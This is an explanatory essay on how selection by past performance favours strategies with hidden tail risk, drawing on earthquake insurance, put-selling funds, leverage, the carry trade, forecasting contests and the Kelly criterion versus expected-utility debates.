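# Why competition favors strategies with hidden tail risk

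## How steady gains can hide a rare large loss

A tail-selling strategy collects small, regular gains in exchange for bearing a rare and very large loss. Insurers do this, and so do traders who sell protection against stock market crashes. The name comes from statistics. On a plot of a strategy's possible outcomes by likelihood, the common results form a hump in the middle and the rare, extreme ones form a thin tail at either end. Here "tail" means the end with the very large losses, though strictly speaking the seller is selling protection against those losses.

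Until the loss arrives, such a strategy looks better than a cautious one that earns less in ordinary times but has no such loss. People who choose between the two by past results will tend to pick the one with the hidden risk. Economists have worried about this for decades, mostly in connection with banks and hedge funds (lightly regulated investment funds for institutions and wealthy clients). Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, argued that a fund manager can most easily conceal risks that pay generously most of the time but have a small chance of severe consequences.

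### An earthquake policy, a put option and a leveraged bond

In 1999 the California Earthquake Authority, a publicly managed home insurer, earned $406.4 million in premiums and had losses of $756,624, according to Rough Notes' *The Roaring 1990s*. That is about 19 cents of losses for every $100 of premium. Someone who saw only the 1999 accounts would think it was an exceptionally good business.

Five years earlier, the Northridge earthquake had struck Los Angeles. Insurance Journal (2001) put the claims at $15.3 billion, compared with $3.95 billion in earthquake premiums that all California insurers had collected from 1969 through 1994. The comparison is rough, partly because few buildings had earthquake cover in earlier decades, so insurers collected little in premiums (Roth 1998, *Earthquake Insurance Protection in California*). Many Northridge claims also fell under ordinary homeowners',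 business and car policies. But in an early 1995 survey that Roth reproduces, the earthquake policies alone had cost insurers about $6.6 billion, more than all the earthquake premiums collected over those 26 years.

A car insurer pays for thousands of separate accidents, so last year's total is a decent guide to this year's. An earthquake insurer faces what Oregon State University's *Earthquake Insurance* calls "a single gigantic 'accident'", and past claims are a poor guide to the next one. Even after the Northridge earthquake had happened, the industry first estimated insured losses from it at $2.5 billion, and by July 1995 the estimate had risen to $12.5 billion.

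The same bargain exists in financial markets. A put option is a contract that pays its owner if a price falls below a set level, called the strike. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and an investor pays $1 for a three-month put with a strike of 93. If the index ends above 93, the seller keeps the dollar and owes nothing. If it ends at 70, the seller owes $23. The economics blog Econbrowser describes a put as an insurance policy on shares, which is a nearly exact comparison.

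*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) calculates what a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund only sold puts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with strikes about 7% below the market. It would have returned 2,721% over the eight years, against 367% for the index, and lost money in 6 of the 96 months, against 36 for the index. Its worst stretch was August and September 1998, when Russia's default shook markets and the fund would have lost 18.3% and then 16.2%. It would still have finished that year up 87.3%, and it would not have suffered a ruinous loss at any point in the eight years.

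Part of that return came from leverage, which means investing with borrowed money or, as here, taking on obligations much larger than one's own capital. Leverage multiplies both gains and losses, so it can turn a mild tail loss into a ruinous one. Suppose an investor with $10 of her own borrows $90 at 4% and buys $100 of slightly risky bonds that pay 4.3%. In an ordinary year, she collects $4.30 from the bonds and pays $3.60 on the loan, leaving 70 cents, a 7% return on her $10. If the price of the bonds instead falls by 9.7%, she loses $9.70 on the price, collects $4.30 and pays $3.60, for a loss of $9, or 90% of her money. Without the loan, she would have lost 5.4%.

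Her lenders may not wait for the end of the year, either. *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns* (Jiang and Kelly, 2012) describes how a large enough shock can leave a leveraged fund unable to meet its lenders' demands for collateral, which drives its value to zero. Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998, is the famous case. Many other funds had less severe losses that autumn. Rajan notes that for funds trading on small price gaps between bonds, the worst average monthly loss between 1990 and 1997 was 2.58%. They then lost 6.45% in September 1998 and 6.09% in October.

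The evidence is less clear on how much of the tail risk in real hedge funds comes from borrowing. Jiang and Kelly found that the funds most exposed to crashes tended not to use leverage. But Agarwal, Ruenzi and Weigert (2016), in *Tail risk in hedge funds*, found that exposure rose with leverage among funds that invest mainly in shares. A fund can also take on large tail risk without borrowing, for instance by selling puts.

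### Two strategies with almost the same average

Comparing the leveraged bond investor with a neighbor who lends her own money safely at 4% is a convenient way to work through the argument.

| | Cautious strategy | Tail-selling strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year (probability 97%) | +4% | +7% |
| Bad year (probability 3%) | +4% | −90% |
| Expected return | 4% | about 4.1% |

The expected return is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the tail seller it is 0.97 × 7% − 0.03 × 90% = 6.79% − 2.70% = 4.09%, only slightly higher than for the cautious strategy. If the chance of a bad year were 3.1% instead of 3%, the cautious strategy would have the higher expected return.

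After ten ordinary years, an onlooker sees the tail-selling strategy well ahead of the cautious one, not tied with it. The tail-selling strategy has turned $100 into $197, while the cautious one has turned it into $148. A bad year then brings a 90% loss, which leaves the tail seller with less than $20. Losses this large have happened. The law firm Seward & Kissel (2022) summarized an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, against an investment adviser some of whose funds lost more than 90% in the market turmoil of March 2020.

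### What makes a tail risk hidden

Hidden tail risk is exposure to a rare large loss that does not show in the record or measure used to judge a strategy. People easily confuse it with volatility, well-known risks, and fraud.

Volatility is the size of a strategy's ordinary ups and downs, usually measured by the standard deviation of its returns. A fund that gains 30% one year and loses 20% the next is volatile, and its clients find out quickly. In the example pair, the tail-selling strategy has a standard deviation of zero over a run of ordinary years, because it earns 7% in each of them. Its true standard deviation, which includes the bad year at its proper weight, is 16.5 percentage points. Lo remarks that strategies of this kind tend to have rather low standard deviations, but his own invented fund was more volatile from month to month than the index (5.8% against 3.6%). The fund still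 looked good because its returns were so high that its reward per unit of volatility was about twice the index's.

Not every tail risk is hidden. A catastrophe bond is a bond whose buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster strikes, and Jamaica has used such bonds to insure itself against hurricanes. The World Bank issued one for Jamaica in 2024 that paid investors 7% above American money-market rates, according to Insurance Journal's *Catastrophe Bonds Absorb ‘Black Swan’ Event Dealt by Melissa* (2025). When Hurricane Melissa hit the island in October 2025, its central pressure and path met the agreed conditions, and Jamaica received the full $150 million (World Bank, 2025). Even so, when the World Bank offered a replacement in May 2026, investors asked for more than was on sale, and the bank raised the amount to $200 million (World Bank, 2026).

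Buyers of Jamaica's catastrophe bond knew the risk they were taking. The World Bank's *Case Study Jamaica 2026 Cat Bond* lists a 3.86% chance each year of some loss, a 1.08% chance of losing everything, and an average loss of 2.48% a year, against a risk margin of 6.75%. Buyers of catastrophe bonds normally receive such figures, according to the Global Risk Institute. The bond's payoff is much like that of the tail-selling strategy in the table, but the prospectus discloses the tail risk and the price reflects it. Lo similarly says that catastrophe reinsurers bear tail risk knowingly and set aside capital for it.

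Whether a risk is hidden therefore depends on what information an investor has. A fund that buys Jamaica's bond has read the probabilities, but a client of that fund who sees only years of good returns may not know that a hurricane could end them.

Of the three, fraud is the hardest to keep separate, because selling tail risk gives people strong reasons to lie. LJM, a Chicago investment firm, sold options on the S&P 500 and aimed for returns of 8 to 12% a year in its main fund. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2021), clients kept asking how much they could lose on the worst day. The founder wrote in an internal email that the honest answers were ugly and added, "Hell I would run." The firm gave clients a figure of 20% for the main fund. The SEC alleged that the firm got this figure by doubling the fund's worst daily loss so far and rounding up, while its own daily stress tests often showed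 possible losses near or above 100%. Money under management grew from about $450 million to about $1.3 billion in two years. The funds then lost more than $1 billion, roughly 80% of their value, over two trading days in February 2018.

The alleged fraud was in LJM's statements about risk. The strategy and its gains were real, whereas the operator of a Ponzi scheme invents the profits. Even without the false statements, the tail risk would have been hidden from any client who judged LJM by its returns. An honest manager can run the same strategy and believe that the good years come from skill.

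### The argument in four premises

Selection is any process that gives more money, use or copies to whatever has performed better so far. Savers who move their money to last year's best fund are selecting. So is a bank that promotes its most profitable trader, or a company that adopts the AI model with the highest test score. The stretch of past performance that they act on is the selection window. The claim that selection favors hidden tail risk, to the cost of those who rely on it, rests on four premises:

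1. A record of past gains usually omits the loss.
2. Whoever selects relies on that record, over a window shorter than the usual wait for the loss.
3. When the loss comes, it falls too late or on others, and so does not undo the selection.
4. The strategy is worse than its rivals once the loss is counted.

Rajan worries that managers take on tail risk because their pay rewards it. The argument from selection is broader because it applies even when no one takes the risk deliberately. If some managers take it on by accident and others do not, the first group will have better records in most years, and money will flow to them.

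Each premise can fail, though, and each needs its own test. The first fails when the record includes a disaster, either because the record is long or through bad luck. In the example pair, a bad year comes once every 33 years on average, so most ten-year records won't include one, but a 100-year record probably will.

The buyers of Jamaica's new bond are an exception to the second premise, because they had the odds in writing and did not have to infer them from past returns. Fund investors seldom have such information. Rajan argues that true performance shows only over a period far longer than the one over which the average manager is paid.

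The cases differ on the third premise. LJM's clients bore the loss of more than $1 billion. The firm and its two portfolio managers settled in 2025 without admitting or denying the allegations, and agreed to pay about $6 million in total, according to SEC (2025) figures. California's insurers paid for Northridge themselves, and that loss did reverse the selection, at least for a while. Roth reports that up to 90% of them stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners' policies, because state law required anyone selling such a policy to offer earthquake cover too.

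The fourth premise is probably the most open to dispute. Somebody has to insure houses against earthquakes, and if the premiums are high enough, the insurer makes money even after paying for disasters. In Jiang and Kelly's data, which run from 1994 to 2009 and include the crises of 1998 and 2008, the funds most exposed to crashes earned about 6% a year more than the least exposed. Agarwal and colleagues found a gap of 4.68% a year in data that end in 2012. Even in the example pair, the tail seller's expected return is 0.09 percentage points higher. Any case against tail selling has to rest on something other than the average return, such as what happens to an investor who reinvests everything each year, which is the concern behind the Kelly criterion for sizing bets.

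## What a record without the loss can prove

The first premise of the argument is that a record of past gains usually omits the loss. The tail seller in the example pair has a 3% chance of a bad year. If the years are independent, the chance of avoiding a bad year is 74% over ten years (0.97^10) and 54% over twenty. Even a saver who studies a twenty-year record, which few funds can offer, will see no loss more often than not.

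### The rule of three

A saver looking at a clean record wants to know how large the risk behind it could be. Suppose the loss has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no loss is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest p not rejected satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

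Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. Under the rule, a surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident that its rate is no more than about 3%. They give the rule for more than 30 cases, because the approximation is loose for short records. For ten years without a loss, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%.

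Ten years without the loss cannot rule out a 26% yearly chance of losing 90%, which would mean an expected return of about −18% a year. Ruling out a 3% chance takes about 98 loss-free years. In the example pair, the cautious strategy has the higher expected return once the yearly risk passes 3.1%, so nobody could establish from the record alone, within a working life, that the tail seller was the better choice.

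More frequent reports don't help. Ten years of monthly results give 120 trials and a bound of 2.5% a month, which is again 26% over a year. Pooling similar funds adds little, because a single crash would hit them all. A hundred funds that each sold puts for ten years have a thousand fund-years of results, but these hold little more information than one fund's ten years. The same bound limits what a test run without failures can show about an AI model's rare failures.

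*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* argues that the rule gives a pessimistic limit, and that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. That is fair, and a clean record does provide some evidence of safety, though it is weak. Suppose the saver starts out thinking a fund is equally likely to be safe or to carry the 3% risk. After ten clean years she should put the chance of hidden risk at 42%, and after twenty at 35%.

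### Capital Decimation Partners and the Sharpe ratio

Investors are more likely to look at a strategy's Sharpe ratio than to count its loss-free years. The ratio is the strategy's average return above the safe interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A high ratio means a lot of excess return for each unit of volatility.

Capital Decimation Partners, Lo's imaginary put-selling fund, did very well on this measure. *Systemic Risk and Hedge Funds* (Chan, Getmansky and colleagues, 2005), which Lo co-wrote, shows how it traded. The fund starts with $10 million. On December 20, 1991, with the S&P 500 at 387.04, it sells 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360, each covering 100 units of the index, at $4.625 a unit. That brings in about $1.06 million. By January 17 the index has risen to 418.86 and the puts have fallen to $1.125, so the fund is up $805,000, or 8.1%, in four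 weeks. It then sells another 1,950 contracts with a strike of 390, and continues this way for eight years.

The fund returned an average of 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the index, and its annual Sharpe ratio was 1.94, against 0.98. Chan and colleagues warn that institutions that allocate money by measured volatility could give such funds unusually large amounts.

The Sharpe ratio misleads partly because its standard deviation covers only the ups and downs that happened. In the example pair, with the cautious 4% as the safe rate, the tail seller beats that rate by 3 points in every ordinary year. A run of such years has no variation, so the measured ratio is infinite. The true ratio, with the bad year weighted by its probability, is 0.09 divided by 16.5, or about 0.005. One bad year in a ten-year record lowers the measured ratio to about −0.2, so no ten-year record comes close to the true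 figure.

Even a correct standard deviation would not describe the shape of the returns. It would be 16.5 points both for the tail seller and for a fund that swings up or down by 16.5 points every year.

There was a clue in the monthly returns of Lo's fund, though. In April 1994 the index fell 5.3% and the fund lost only 0.1%, but in August 1998 the index fell 8.9% and the fund lost 18.3%. Someone who compared those two months could have guessed that the fund's losses would grow much faster than the fall in the index. But the fund gained 27.0% in October 1998 and 22.8% in November, and most clients would probably have stopped asking about the August loss.

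### The peso problem and the carry trade

Besides past returns, market prices are also evidence of risk, because they can reflect losses that have not happened yet. From 1954 Mexico held the peso at 8 American cents. In the years before 1976, pesos sold for less than that in the forward market, where traders agree today on a price for currency they will exchange later. Anyone who bought pesos forward and sold them at the official rate made money, so the forward price looked like a persistent mistake. In 1976 Mexico devalued the peso for the first time in 22 years.

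Suppose traders had seen a 5% chance each year of a 40% devaluation. The fair price for a peso one year ahead would have been 2% below the official rate, or 7.84 cents. A researcher whose data stopped in early 1976 would have found the forward price wrong every year, even though the traders had the odds right. Economists call this a peso problem, a statistical error that arises when the data don't include a rare event that people rightly feared. As the Philadelphia Fed's *Understanding Asset Values* (2000) explains, prices that allow for an extreme outcome can make a sound market look flawed.

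The currency carry trade may be a modern case. An investor borrows in a currency with low interest rates, lends in one with high rates, and earns the difference unless the high-interest currency falls. *Do Peso Problems Explain the Returns to the Carry Trade?* (Burnside, Eichenbaum and colleagues, working paper, 2008, revised 2010) tracks this trade in 20 currencies from 1976 to July 2009. The trade returned an average of 4.8% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.911, compared with 0.373 for American shares. In its worst month, it lost 8.9%.

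They tested whether the data were missing a crash by adding currency options that would protect the investor if exchange rates moved against her. With the options, the average payoff across six currencies between 1987 and 2009 fell from 3.0% to 1.6% a year. After they adjusted for standard measures of risk, the remaining payoff was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that the unhedged return was payment for the risk of an event that had not yet occurred.

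They estimate that the event they inferred brings a loss of only about 2% in the month when it strikes, which is smaller than the crash one would expect. For such a small loss to explain the return, investors must value a dollar in that month about 106 times as highly as in a normal month, presumably because much else is going wrong at the time. The figure of 106 depends on a 1.4% yearly chance of disaster, which they took from other research, and doubling that chance would halve the figure. They admit that their method can always find numbers that fit, but the same figure also explained the returns on American shares. If they are right, the record hides the bad timing of the loss more than its size.

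Jurek (2013), in *Crash-Neutral Currency Carry Trades*, reached the opposite conclusion using different options. Burnside and colleagues had used options that pay out after almost any adverse move, which also covered ordinary losses. Jurek used cheaper options that pay out only after a large adverse move, and insured each currency pair directly rather than through the US dollar. Between 1999 and 2012, this crash protection cost less than 10% of the trade's return, or 20 to 30% with a conservative allowance for option trading costs. Most of the profit remained after paying for the protection, so the absence of a crash from the record could not explain it.

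Jurek's hedge is the better test of the crash explanation because it removes crash risk and little else, but it does not settle the matter. In an earlier draft, with data to 2008, Jurek found that hedged returns were indistinguishable from zero once the portfolio had no net exposure to the dollar. The test also assumes that the options were not underpriced. Jurek checked this by comparing the volatility implied by option prices with the volatility that followed, but a record missing a crash would bias that comparison too. And the carry trade's 35% fall in 2008 came over a run of bad months, which insurance against sudden crashes covers poorly.

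Crash risk may matter more for less stable currencies. In *Carry Trade and Currency Crash Risk*, Mavuş Kütük and van Wijnbergen (2025) studied the dollar and the Turkish lira and found that expected returns rise with the risk of a crash, as they should if investors demand payment for bearing it. Option prices are an imperfect guide to the odds of a crash because they also reflect what people will pay to avoid one. The former options trader Nassim Taleb and the investment researcher Antti Ilmanen disagree about whether option buyers overpay.

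### Can forecasting contests find good judges of tail risk?

An investor could also ask people who have shown good judgment elsewhere. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, helped lead a team that won a series of forecasting tournaments for American intelligence agencies. The organizers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and over four years and more than 400 questions, the team's scores were 25 to 70% lower than its rivals'.

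It is much harder to find out whether such people also judge tails well. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) quotes a 2013 passage in which Taleb and Tetlock wrote that nobody had worked out how to run a tournament for probabilities below 1%, and that nobody was likely to live long enough to finish one. The Brier score is part of the difficulty. If an event has a true chance of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% has overstated the risk tenfold, yet his expected score is worse by only 0.00008.

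Taleb and Tetlock later fell out over the tournament program. Taleb and two co-authors called it a masquerade that passed off a contest as a way to assess tails. In *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied that the program had never aimed to assess tails, and that the organizers had deliberately picked events that experts thought 10 to 90% likely. Tetlock and his co-authors accepted that the benefits of their methods probably shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and said that nobody knew how rare an event had to be before the benefits disappeared.

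But they also argued that Taleb cannot do without probabilities. Nobody can prepare for every catastrophe, and choosing which ones to prepare for relies on some judgment of how likely each one is. They asked what a prudent American president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic had risen from 1% to 10%.

Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, answered that skill at judging the chance of passing a threshold says nothing about the damage beyond it. For a loss X and a threshold K, losses above K add this much to the expected loss:

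K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity.

A forecaster who judges P(X > K) accurately knows only the first term, which is not enough to determine the total. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing more than $10 million, so that the first term is $100,000. If the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x³, the total is $150,000. If it falls in proportion to 1/x^1.1, the total is $1.1 million. If it falls in proportion to 1/x or more slowly, the total is infinite, and Taleb and colleagues place wars and pandemics in that class.

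The objection is weaker when losses are capped. A bad year in the example pair costs exactly 90%, and a put seller can never owe more than the strike. An investor can then calculate the worst loss and mainly needs to know how likely it is.

Tetlock and colleagues also challenged Taleb to be as open about the results of his own crash-hedging strategies. Taleb and colleagues replied that a single track record proves nothing, particularly in trading, where records can hide tail risks. This is a good answer, and it restates the first premise. But they then weakened it by asking why the forecasters aren't rich if they are so good, which treats a financial record as evidence of skill.

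Tetlock (2025) lists a paper with Karger and others that reports first results from a tournament on existential risks, but nobody will be able to score the tournament's longest-range forecasts for a very long time. No contest has yet shown that its winners are good judges of tail risk.

### Other histories, stress tests and positions

An investor can learn more by including data from other times and places. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information when an event has not yet occurred, because "it is better to be candid than conservative". Suppose an investor finds 100 years of results from comparable strategies in other countries and decades, with three disasters. Adding the fund's own ten clean years makes three disasters in 110 years, or 2.7% a year. This estimate depends almost entirely on the outside data, but it is far more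 useful than the ceiling of 26% from the fund's record alone. It is only reliable if the outside data are truly comparable, and even data from the same country may not be, since Mexico's 22 quiet years before 1976 would have been poor evidence about the 23rd.

A stress test estimates how much the current portfolio would lose in a given shock, regardless of how likely that shock is. On its first day, Capital Decimation Partners had $10 million of capital and $1.06 million in premiums. Its puts covered 230,000 units of the index, so it would have lost all of that money if the index had fallen 19% by March, to about 312, which was 48 points below the strike. American shares had lost 23% in October 1987 alone, by Burnside and colleagues' figures. Anyone who knew the fund's positions and remembered 1987 could have seen that it might be wiped out, even before it had a record.

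But the investor has to get the results, and according to the SEC, LJM gave its clients a far lower figure than its own tests showed. A list of positions isn't always enough for outsiders to run the test themselves, either. Chan and colleagues invented a second fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, which trades 500 securities. In one of them, a stock that starts at $40, the manager buys more as the price falls and sells as it rises. These trades reproduce the sale of a two-year put on 10 million shares with a strike of $25, though they look like ordinary bargain hunting. If the stock collapses, the manager keeps buying all the way down. Even a client who received every position each week would have to work out what the manager would do next to see this.

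## Average return against long-run growth

Suppose an investor knows the true odds of the example pair, including the tail seller's 3% yearly chance of losing 90%. Tail selling still has the slightly higher expected return, but whether it is the better choice for her depends largely on whether she reinvests her earnings.

### Two kinds of average

*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) illustrates the problem with a coin toss. Heads increases the player's wealth by 50% and tails reduces it by 40%, so the average gain is 5% per toss. Roger Farmer's *The Peters Paradox* follows $100 through two tosses. The player ends with $225 a quarter of the time, $90 half the time and $36 a quarter of the time. The average is $110.25, a gain of 5% per toss, but three in four players lose money.

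The gap widens with more tosses. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. In a long game, heads and tails come up about equally often, so almost every player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a toss. The average over all players still grows by 5% a toss because a very few of them become extremely rich.

The average over all players is called the ensemble average, and the average growth of one player over a long game is called the time average. A quantity is ergodic if these two averages are equal, and reinvested wealth is not ergodic.

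The time average takes a few lines to derive. Each year multiplies an investor's wealth by a growth factor R, such as 1.07 after a gain of 7% or 0.10 after a loss of 90%. If she reinvests everything, after n years she has

Wₙ = W₀ × R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and dividing by n gives her average yearly growth:

(1/n) ln(Wₙ/W₀) = (1/n)(ln R₁ + ln R₂ + … + ln Rₙ)

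If the years are independent and have the same odds, the law of large numbers applies to this sum, and the average settles down to the expected value of ln R. That is the long-run growth rate. For the example pair it is:

- Tail-selling strategy: 0.97 × ln 1.07 + 0.03 × ln 0.10 = 0.06563 − 0.06908 = −0.00345, or about −0.3% a year
- Cautious strategy: ln 1.04 = 0.0392, or about +3.9% a year

The tail seller needs 34 ordinary years to recover from one bad year, and a bad year comes every 33 years on average.

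If 1,000 tail sellers start with $100 each and have independent luck, about 48 of them will go a century without a bad year and finish with almost $87,000 each. Another 147 will have one bad year and finish with about $8,100. The other 805 will finish with $760 or less, while every cautious investor will have $5,050. The tail sellers will still average about $5,500, but three-quarters of their money will belong to the 48 who never had a bad year. Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023) remark in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* that very rare events dominate the ordinary average in growing populations of bacteria.

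The 1,000 could all earn close to the ensemble average by pooling their money and sharing it out again every year, but only if their bad years came at different times. A market crash would hit them all at once.

A cautious investor's higher growth rate also takes a long time to show. For the first 22 years, a tail seller is more likely than not to be ahead. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* makes the same point about business ventures and speculative shares, where the strategy with the best growth rate can take a very long time to win. Anyone who picks investors on ten or twenty years of results is therefore unlikely to see the difference in growth rates.

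### Kelly's gambler

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, asked how much a gambler should stake to make his money grow as fast as possible. The gambler gets baseball results over a private wire while bookmakers are still taking even-money bets, and the wire is right with probability q. If he bets everything each time, his expected wealth after N bets is (2q)ᴺ times what he started with. No other plan has a higher expectation, but this one leaves him broke the first time the wire is wrong.

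Suppose he bets a fixed fraction f of his money instead. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so his long-run growth rate is

G(f) = q ln(1 + f) + p ln(1 − f)

At the maximum the slope is zero, so q/(1 + f) = p/(1 − f), which gives f = q − p. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, he should bet 20% of his money. The Kelly criterion is the general rule of betting the share that maximizes the long-run growth rate. For a single bet at other odds, that share equals the edge (the expected profit per dollar bet) divided by the odds (the profit per dollar bet if the bet wins).

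Blume (2011), in *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets*, works through an example of 50 even-money bets, each with a two-thirds chance of winning. A gambler who stakes everything on every bet has an expected final wealth of 1.77 million times his starting sum, but about a 1.6-in-a-billion chance of having any money left. A gambler who follows the Kelly rule and stakes a third of his money each time will typically multiply it by about 17.

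Blume also proves a result that doesn't require waiting for the long run. At any date, the chance that an investor using some other strategy has more than t times the Kelly investor's wealth is at most 1/t. So a tail seller has at most a 10% chance of being ten times richer than a Kelly investor with the same choices. (Whether markets actually end up in the hands of Kelly investors is a separate question.)

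Bacteria face a similar problem. Lacoste and colleagues describe a simple model in which growing cells double in number each period but die if an antibiotic arrives, while dormant cells survive but don't multiply. If the antibiotic arrives in 5% of periods, a population with no dormant cells has the highest average size after one period, but it is certain to die out eventually. Long-run growth is fastest when 10% of the cells are dormant.

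### The best mix of the example pair

An investor does not have to choose one strategy or the other. Suppose she puts a share f of her wealth in the tail-selling strategy and the rest in the cautious one, and restores those shares every year. Her growth factor is 1.04 + 0.03f in an ordinary year and 1.04 − 0.94f in a bad one, so her long-run growth rate is

g(f) = 0.97 ln(1.04 + 0.03f) + 0.03 ln(1.04 − 0.94f)

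Setting the slope to zero gives

f = 1.04 × (0.97 × 0.03 − 0.03 × 0.94) / (0.03 × 0.94) = 1.04 × 0.0009 / 0.0282 ≈ 0.033

The 0.0009 is the difference between the two expected returns, 0.09 percentage points. Under the Kelly criterion, she would therefore put about 3% of her wealth in the tail-selling strategy.

| Share in tail selling | Ordinary year | Bad year | Long-run growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
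| 0% | +4.0% | +4.0% | 3.92% |
| 3.3% | +4.1% | +0.9% | 3.92% |
| 25% | +4.8% | −19.5% | 3.85% |
| 50% | +5.5% | −43.0% | 3.51% |
| 75% | +6.3% | −66.5% | 2.60% |
| 100% | +7.0% | −90.0% | −0.34% |

Even the best mix raises her growth rate by only about $1.50 a year for every $100,000 she has. With more than 6.6% in tail selling, her money grows more slowly than if she held none. Yet every increase in that share improves her results in ordinary years, so a client who had seen only those years would rank the mixes in almost exactly the reverse order of their long-run growth.

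The calculation is also very sensitive to the chance of a bad year, and underestimating that chance can cost her much more than overestimating it. If she thinks it is 2% instead of 3%, she will put 39% of her wealth in tail selling, and her growth rate will fall to 3.70%. If she thinks it is 1%, she will put in 75% and grow at 2.61%. If she thinks it is 4%, she will stay out altogether, which costs her only the $1.50.

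Blume gives a general limit on the growth lost to such mistakes. If the true probabilities are pₛ and the investor believes qₛ, she loses at most the relative entropy, Σ pₛ ln(pₛ/qₛ), in growth a year. In the example pair, she loses exactly that much as long as her mistaken belief still leads her to mix the two strategies. If she believes the chance of a bad year is 1% when it is 3%, she loses 0.97 ln(0.97/0.99) + 0.03 ln(0.03/0.01) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points a year, and ten years without a bad one would do little to correct her belief.

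Many investors who like Kelly's idea stake less than the full Kelly amount. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, Ziemba (2016) reports 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with a 14% edge, starting from $1,000. With full Kelly stakes, the median run ended with $17,269 and the worst with $18. With half the stakes, the median was $8,043 and the worst was $145. About 13% of the full Kelly runs failed to finish ahead, compared with about 5% of the half Kelly runs.

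### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that none of this obliges anyone to maximize growth. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he grants that someone who maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth will almost certainly end up richer than he will, given enough rounds, but he still prefers to follow his own "tastes for risk".

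Economists usually describe such tastes with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth. Under expected utility theory, an investor should choose the option with the highest average utility. An investor whose utility is the logarithm of wealth will invest the Kelly share. One who values every extra dollar equally will put everything in the tail-selling strategy, because it has the higher expected return. One whose utility is −1/W, where W is wealth, will put in 1.7%, half the Kelly share, because this function penalizes low wealth more heavily than the logarithm does.

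These investors would still disagree even if they all looked far ahead, because each investor's best mix for one year is also the best for a hundred. If the years are independent, the expected value of W after n years is the one-year figure raised to the nth power, and the same is true of 1/W.

In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain where the disagreement comes from. They show that over a long horizon, most utility functions make the choice depend on histories that will almost certainly not happen. In the example pair, the investor who values every dollar equally chooses as if a bad year came roughly once in 350 years, because most of the expected money lies in such lucky histories. An investor with the utility −1/W who considers staking everything gives the most weight to histories in which about a quarter of the years are bad. Only logarithmic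 utility gives the most weight to the typical history, in which three years in a hundred are bad. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether people ought to care so much about unlikely events.

Samuelson's objection is mathematically correct, and Ziemba, who defends Kelly investing, accepts it. Kelly had already conceded part of it. He wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values having a fortune compared with being broke. He also allowed that the rule depends on reinvestment. A gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not his winnings should maximize his expected return. By the same reasoning, someone who stakes a fresh $100 every year and spends the gains would earn slightly more in a typical century from tail selling ($409) than from the cautious strategy ($400).

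### Peters and the ergodicity dispute

Peters thinks economists went wrong much earlier, when they averaged over possible outcomes. An investor can't collect other players' winnings in the coin toss, or the winnings she would have had if her own tosses had landed differently. She experiences the time average, so he thinks she should maximize that. Peters argues that a player has reason enough to refuse the bet because her wealth would shrink if she kept playing, whereas economists explain the refusal by a personal dislike of risk. He credits the underlying mathematics to earlier writers, including Kelly, and claims only the ergodic framing as new.

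Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answer that expected utility theory makes no assumption about ergodicity. It can rank gambles that someone takes only once, since averaging over possible outcomes doesn't require anyone to receive them all. They also give an example in which the growth rate seems a bad guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she ends with a small fraction of a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10 to the power of 200,000. A has the higher average growth rate, but B gives her $10 million with a probability above 99.9%. Doctor, Wakker and Wang expect virtually everyone to choose B.

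B is a tail-selling strategy, and choosing it seems sensible. The example works partly because a billionth of a cent has a much higher logarithm than a far smaller fraction of a cent, though neither will buy anything, and partly because the disaster is unlikely to happen in only three rounds. Peters could reply that time averages describe long runs, but then the theory offers little help to people who play only a few rounds.

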